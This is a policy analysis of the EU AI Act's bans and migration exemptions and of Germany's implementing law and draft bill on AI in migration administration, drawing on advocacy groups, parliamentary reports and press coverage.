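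Sombetzki's other main concern was supervision. The bill made the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways, the main AI regulator. For police, migration, border control and the courts, it created a special chamber made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. The bill describes the chamber as independent, but the government has the final say on all three appointments. Sombetzki wanted the data protection authorities to do the job, which is the AI Act's primary choice. The Act lets countries choose another body if it meets the same standards of independence, so the dispute is about whether the chamber meets them. She also noted that the government had cut the planned number of posts from 99.7 in an August 2025 draft to 33.2.

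The outcome appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the committee's report of 10 June. Sombetzki had complained that the government deleted a promise of an "easily accessible, barrier-free and user-friendly" complaints system, and the committee restored that promise. She had also asked for a permanent advisory board with its own budget and the right to see documents, but the committee instead promised to consult civil society, business and researchers every six months.

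The Greens moved a resolution to turn the marketplace into a binding public register and to create an advisory board. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted it down together with the far-right AfD. The law includes a new register, but it is not public and covers only AI in critical infrastructure, which the AI Act requires countries to register nationally. The AfD opposed the whole law as too bureaucratic, citing an extra €49 million a year and 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur. Its objection was to the supervisory structure. The Bundestag committee's report records no party arguing that a public register would cost too much.

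The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, and it took effect on 29 July, the day after its publication (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). People in Germany can therefore complain to an official body about AI practices that the EU banned in February 2025.

The impact assessments and the EU database entries will take longer. On 8 July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a regulation intended to simplify the Act's implementation. The rules that classify systems as high-risk in fields such as welfare, policing and asylum now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Articles 27 and 49 depend on that classification, so no German authority has to comply with either as of December 2026. The Act allows until August 2030 for systems that authorities already use, such as the dialect software.

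The German government must complete its first evaluation of the new supervisory structure by the end of January 2028. By then, the regulators will have had about eight weeks of experience with the high-risk rules.

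## The AI Act's bans and migration exemptions, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021 the European Commission turned the plans that Penner and Chiusi had described into a formal proposal for the AI Act. Over the next three years, AlgorithmWatch and many allies lobbied for the Act to ban certain uses of AI on migrants, and mostly failed. The demands below are the organisations' positions and may not reflect Penner's own view of the Act.

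### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that mark exams, rank job applicants or help to examine asylum claims, under certain conditions. The supplier must check the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that humans can oversee it, and the deployer must assign competent people to oversee it. Chatbots and some other systems only have to be identified as machines. The Act imposes no special duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

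The Act therefore bans employers from using software to read employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety purposes, but allows border guards to use the same software on asylum seekers as a high-risk system.

### The three bans that campaigners wanted

Campaigners wanted to ban forecasting tools that help states stop migrants before they arrive, software that rates the risk posed by individual migrants, and lie detectors and emotion recognition at borders. AlgorithmWatch's *Joint statement*, issued in December 2022 with 191 organisations and individuals, criticised the draft Act for failing to prevent the harm such systems do to people on the move.

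The Commission had proposed none of these bans. The European Parliament adopted part of one in its position of 14 June 2023, but lost it in its deal with the national governments on 8 December 2023. The final text dates from June 2024.

| Use in migration | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting migration movements | Not listed | High-risk | Not listed |
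| Rating the risk an individual poses | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Lie detectors and emotion recognition at borders | High-risk | Emotion recognition banned, lie detectors high-risk | High-risk |

Even Parliament never voted to ban individual risk assessment of migrants. Its position also left unclear whether a tool like iBorderCtrl would be banned, because its makers could have said that it looked for deceit rather than emotions.

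During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch signed a statement by EDRi (2023), a European network of digital rights groups. The signatories wanted the public to be able to see which AI systems private companies supply for sensitive state tasks such as policing. They also wanted fundamental rights, not suppliers' profits, to determine how the state uses these systems.

The outcome on forecasting is the strangest, because Parliament had offered a reasonable compromise. Governments can use the same forecast to prepare beds or to send patrols to a route before anyone reaches the border to ask for asylum. SWP's *Algorithmic Migration* (2026), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, notes that such models promise earlier planning but are methodologically very controversial. Parliament's high-risk classification would have allowed both uses and required suppliers to test the models, but the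 final Act does not require such testing.

### What the exemptions do in practice

During the negotiations, governments argued that police and similar authorities needed to remain able to use AI in essential work and keep sensitive operational data confidential. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*, Rinaldi and Teo (2025) fear that AI at borders will entrench a two-tier system of rights in which migrants have less protection than EU citizens.

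Emotion recognition is the clearest example. Legislators justified banning it in workplaces and schools by citing the risk of discriminatory results and the imbalance of power there. Gunda-Werner-Institut's *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, a critical article from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, objects that refugees face the same problems. It cites a study in which such software rated Black basketball players as more aggressive than white ones. The objection is hard to answer because legislators acknowledged in recital 60 of the Act, which Rinaldi and Teo quote, that people in migration procedures are often particularly vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide. Their dependence is harder to escape than that of employees, who can at least look for another job.

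Rinaldi and Teo also argue that even an accurate lie detector would threaten the freedom to think without scrutiny, because it would attribute intentions to people who have not acted on them.

The practical effect has been small so far. Rinaldi and Teo note that the EU had only tested emotion recognition at its borders. The Act allows lie detectors only where other EU or national law permits them, so classifying them as high-risk does not authorise anyone to use them. The Gunda-Werner-Institut's claim that migration authorities may now officially use emotion recognition is therefore too strong.

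Individual risk assessment matters more, since ETIAS depends on it. The Act bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. But it allows assessments of whether someone might migrate irregularly, classifying them as high-risk. Defenders can argue that the Act at least makes suppliers test and document their software, but this may not prevent what the Gunda-Werner-Institut says happened in the United States. Under Donald Trump's "zero tolerance" policy, officials changed an algorithm so that it always rated undocumented migrants as risky enough to detain. The Act's duties would create a record of such a change, but a government determined to detain people could still choose a very strict threshold.

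Another exemption concerns remote biometric identification, in which a camera picks people out of a crowd by comparing their faces with a database. Normally two trained people must separately confirm a match before the authority acts on it. EU or national law can waive this in migration, asylum, border control and policing if legislators consider it disproportionate. A small border post with one officer on duty at night would benefit from a waiver, but more innocent people would be stopped. Suppose a camera in a port checks 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matches 0.1% of them, or 100 people. If an officer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, ten innocent people face questioning. A second officer who judged independently would reduce that to one. (These figures are only an illustration, and two officers looking at the same pair of photos may well make the same mistake.)

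The Act's restrictions on live facial recognition by police in public spaces do not apply at border checkpoints, because legislators did not count checkpoints as public spaces.

Migration authorities must register their high-risk systems, but only in the closed section of the EU database, which the Commission and certain national regulators can read. Under the 2024 text, even these entries leave out the supplier's description of the system's data and logic and the authority's summary of its impact assessment.

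The German refugee rights organisation PRO ASYL reports in its submission *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) that Germany's asylum office refused to release the pictures it shows asylum seekers in its dialect test, on the grounds that applicants could adapt their answers to deceive the software. That is a fair reason to withhold the pictures. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold the office's data protection impact assessment, for which the office also used it, and it would be weaker still as a reason to hide that a system exists.

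The Gunda-Werner-Institut points out that campaigners could challenge the British visa tool only because they knew about it. But it exaggerates when it says that migration authorities have no transparency duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them.

The EU's large databases have until the end of 2030 to bring their AI components into line with the Act, if those components are in service before 2 August 2027. The extra time has a practical case, since engineers designed these systems years before the Act existed. But travellers will wait longest for protection from the systems that process the most people. The EU has postponed ETIAS indefinitely, so it might miss the 2027 cut-off. If its risk rules count as AI at all, they would then lose the extra time under the Act's 2024 wording.

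The last exemption covers national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states. The Gunda-Werner-Institut calls the exemption a "blank check" because every government can define national security for itself, and notes that Hungary invoked it in 2018 to justify laws against civil society groups. But the Act limits the exemption to systems that authorities use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If border police also use a system for ordinary immigration checks, the Act applies. Such additional uses are hard to discover because governments do not have to register systems they put in this category.

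### From research projects to a longer list of bans

While legislators negotiated, the EU was also paying for new border technology. AlgorithmWatch investigated this spending in a project managed by Chiusi and funded by the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation. Its *Automation on the Move* lists 31 EU-funded research projects, and the 28 with a budget figure cost about €173 million in total. Besides iBorderCtrl and TRESSPASS, the list includes ITFLOWS, which used machine learning to predict migration, and METICOS, which tried to predict how people would react to border surveillance technology.

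The list shows what the EU has paid researchers to develop, but not whether border guards use it. The AI Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so at this stage outsiders depend on what the project teams disclose. AlgorithmWatch's team tried to obtain information about the projects and reported that it had "predictably" failed.

In December 2024 the German technology site Basic Thinking (2024) reported AlgorithmWatch's concern that authoritarian states could acquire the technology. Belarus took part in at least two of the projects until Russia invaded Ukraine. AlgorithmWatch wanted EU countries to use their discretion under the Act to set clear rules on supervision and transparency, and to reduce the defence industry's influence.

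On 8 May 2024 AlgorithmWatch and AFAR, a project on algorithmic fairness for asylum seekers, gathered academics, journalists and campaigners at the Hertie School in Berlin. They concluded, as AlgorithmWatch reported in *How to Rethink Tech in Migration* (2024), that politicians and the public often know about the harms of border technology and support it anyway, so more research will not necessarily change their minds. This conclusion is awkward for an organisation that produces evidence. Participants wanted to challenge the assumption that migration is mainly a security problem. They also considered working with developers before deployment, but worried that this could make repressive projects look respectable.

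The history of the AI Act fits their conclusion, since legislators acknowledged the dangers of emotion recognition and still did not ban it at borders. But most of the participants were critics, and they blamed the appeal of technological solutions and a polarised debate. A simpler explanation is that many voters accept these harms because they want stricter border control.

By February 2026 the list of demands had grown. Amnesty International's *Advocacy-Briefing zur Verteidigung der Rechte von Geflüchteten* (2026), which AlgorithmWatch supported and translated into German, repeats the three earlier demands. It also calls on states to ban facial recognition on recorded footage and the mass exchange of personal data between migration, welfare, police and security authorities, and not to rate individuals by nationality or by stand-ins for sensitive characteristics, such as diet as a clue to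 religion.

The demand on nationality would have the greatest effect. Under EU law, nationality already determines who needs a visa. The briefing's proposed ban on individual risk ratings would not change that, but it would stop ETIAS from using nationality in its risk rules.

Amnesty argues that such profiling is inherently discriminatory because it prejudges people based on characteristics they cannot control. Lower error rates would not answer this argument. But if the software were banned, border guards could still act on their own hunches.

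### Germany's draft law on AI in migration administration

The German cabinet adopted a bill on AI in migration administration on 29 July 2026. It would change the rules for visas and residence permits as well as asylum. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), to give the bill its full name, permits three uses of personal data:

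1. **Developing software.** Authorities may use applicants' data to train and test AI and simpler programs, including data on religion or sexual orientation if they take extra precautions. They may leave in people's names if removing them would seriously reduce the quality of the results.
2. **Monitoring procedures.** Software may search closed cases for patterns in how authorities have decided.
3. **Checking the internet.** If officials have concrete reasons to doubt a statement that matters to the decision, software may compare it with publicly available information online. An official must then assess the result.

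In a hypothetical case, an Iranian asylum seeker says he has become a Christian. If an official has good reason to doubt him, software could search for public posts about his church. It might find posts about Islam by another man with the same name, and the official would have to notice the mistake. After the case closes, monitoring software might include it when calculating how often the office rejects converts. His file might also help train a program that assesses later applicants.

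The government argues that applications keep rising, that offices have too few staff and that similar cases get different results. It rules out hiring more people because budgets are tight and skilled workers are scarce. It insists that officials will still make every decision. Inconsistency is unjust to the applicant who gets the stricter official, and monitoring could reveal it. The government suggests that the analysis could also help uncover discrimination.

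Other parts of the case are weaker. Welfens, Flesch and Quante (2026), in *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*, point out that first-time asylum applications fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025. The bill's estimate of extra costs is also zero, on the grounds that no authority has to use the new powers. That makes sense as an accounting rule, but any authority that uses them will have to pay for software and training.

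Biselli reported in *„Es geht um Entscheidungen über Menschenleben“* (2026) that the federal integration commissioner welcomed the use of AI. At a Bundestag hearing on 23 November, opinions ranged from clear approval to complete rejection, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026). Joscha Rasch of Hesse's interior ministry thought training on existing data was essential for faster and more consistent decisions. Local authorities' associations also hoped for relief, but asked for shared software, clear responsibilities and high security standards.

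On the day of the hearing, *KI in Asylverfahren* (Nicolaus, 2026) reported AlgorithmWatch's warning of a "discriminatory fiasco". AlgorithmWatch had joined Amnesty, PRO ASYL and others in an appeal signed by 37 organisations. *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren* (Reuter, 2026) summarises their demands as better data protection, compulsory independent evaluation, and transparency for applicants and the public. PRO ASYL had asked the government in July to withdraw the ministry's draft, and the welfare association AWO (2026) wanted an independent expert commission to examine the idea before anyone built a system.

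One objection is that software trained on old decisions will learn old mistakes. MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports that 5,338 rejected asylum seekers later received protection in the first half of 2026, 3,529 of them through the courts. Some of them may have won because circumstances had changed, so the figure is not an error rate. The reversals still show, as the Catholic charity Caritas argued, that agreement with past decisions is a poor test of quality.

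The bill tells authorities to prevent "discriminatory algorithms", but Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights complained that it does not explain how to measure discrimination or who should check for it. This is a serious gap because the government wants to train software on names for what they can reveal about a person's origin and religion.

Köver and Biselli (2026), in *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, suspect that monitoring will end up sorting applications into simple and suspicious ones. One question the government itself gives as an example is whether applicants with fake degrees from a certain university often seek the same residence permit. The ministry's June draft, which PRO ASYL quotes, forbade using the results to assess or predict any individual's behaviour, reliability or other characteristics. The cabinet's version forbids only "profiling" as the GDPR defines it, which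 is the *automated* evaluation of a person. An official who distrusts an applicant because of a finding about their university would therefore arguably not break the newer rule.

The promise that humans will decide depends on how carefully they check the AI's work, because an official who trusts a faulty summary will decide on the wrong facts. MiGAZIN's *KI in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports that in Britain, where officials already use AI to summarise asylum interviews, 45 of 203 summaries failed a quality check and 19 more needed further review.

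The computer scientist Alexander Steen told the Bundestag that researchers had extracted names and other personal data from trained language models, so deleting the training data may not be enough to protect that information. An internet search could also reveal sensitive information to the company that runs the search engine. The bill forbids searches that would yield *only* intimate information, but PRO ASYL objects that online material usually mixes intimate and ordinary details, so this protection would rarely apply.

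The data protection association Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz (2026) accused the ministry of ignoring the AI Act's high-risk rules in its first draft. The cabinet's explanation does cite them, relying on the Act's requirement to check training data for bias. But authorities do not have to follow those rules yet, and may have even longer for systems already in use. The bill would take effect the day after its publication, so authorities that moved quickly could use a system for years before the safeguards became binding.

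The organisations also want authorities to tell applicants about any use of AI before making a decision, so that applicants can correct errors. The AI Act will meet part of this demand by requiring notice and, if the decision goes against the applicant, an explanation on request. The Act will not cover the simpler programs that the bill also permits. In *Lieber schlecht als recht*, Priebe and Känner (2026) accept that the offices are chronically overloaded but conclude that the bill does not provide the promised legal certainty.

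The foreign and interior ministries wrote in a joint paper that they wanted the Bundestag to pass the law by summer 2026 (Auswärtiges Amt und BMI, 2025). Köver and Biselli reported on 26 November that the Bundestag was still debating the bill.
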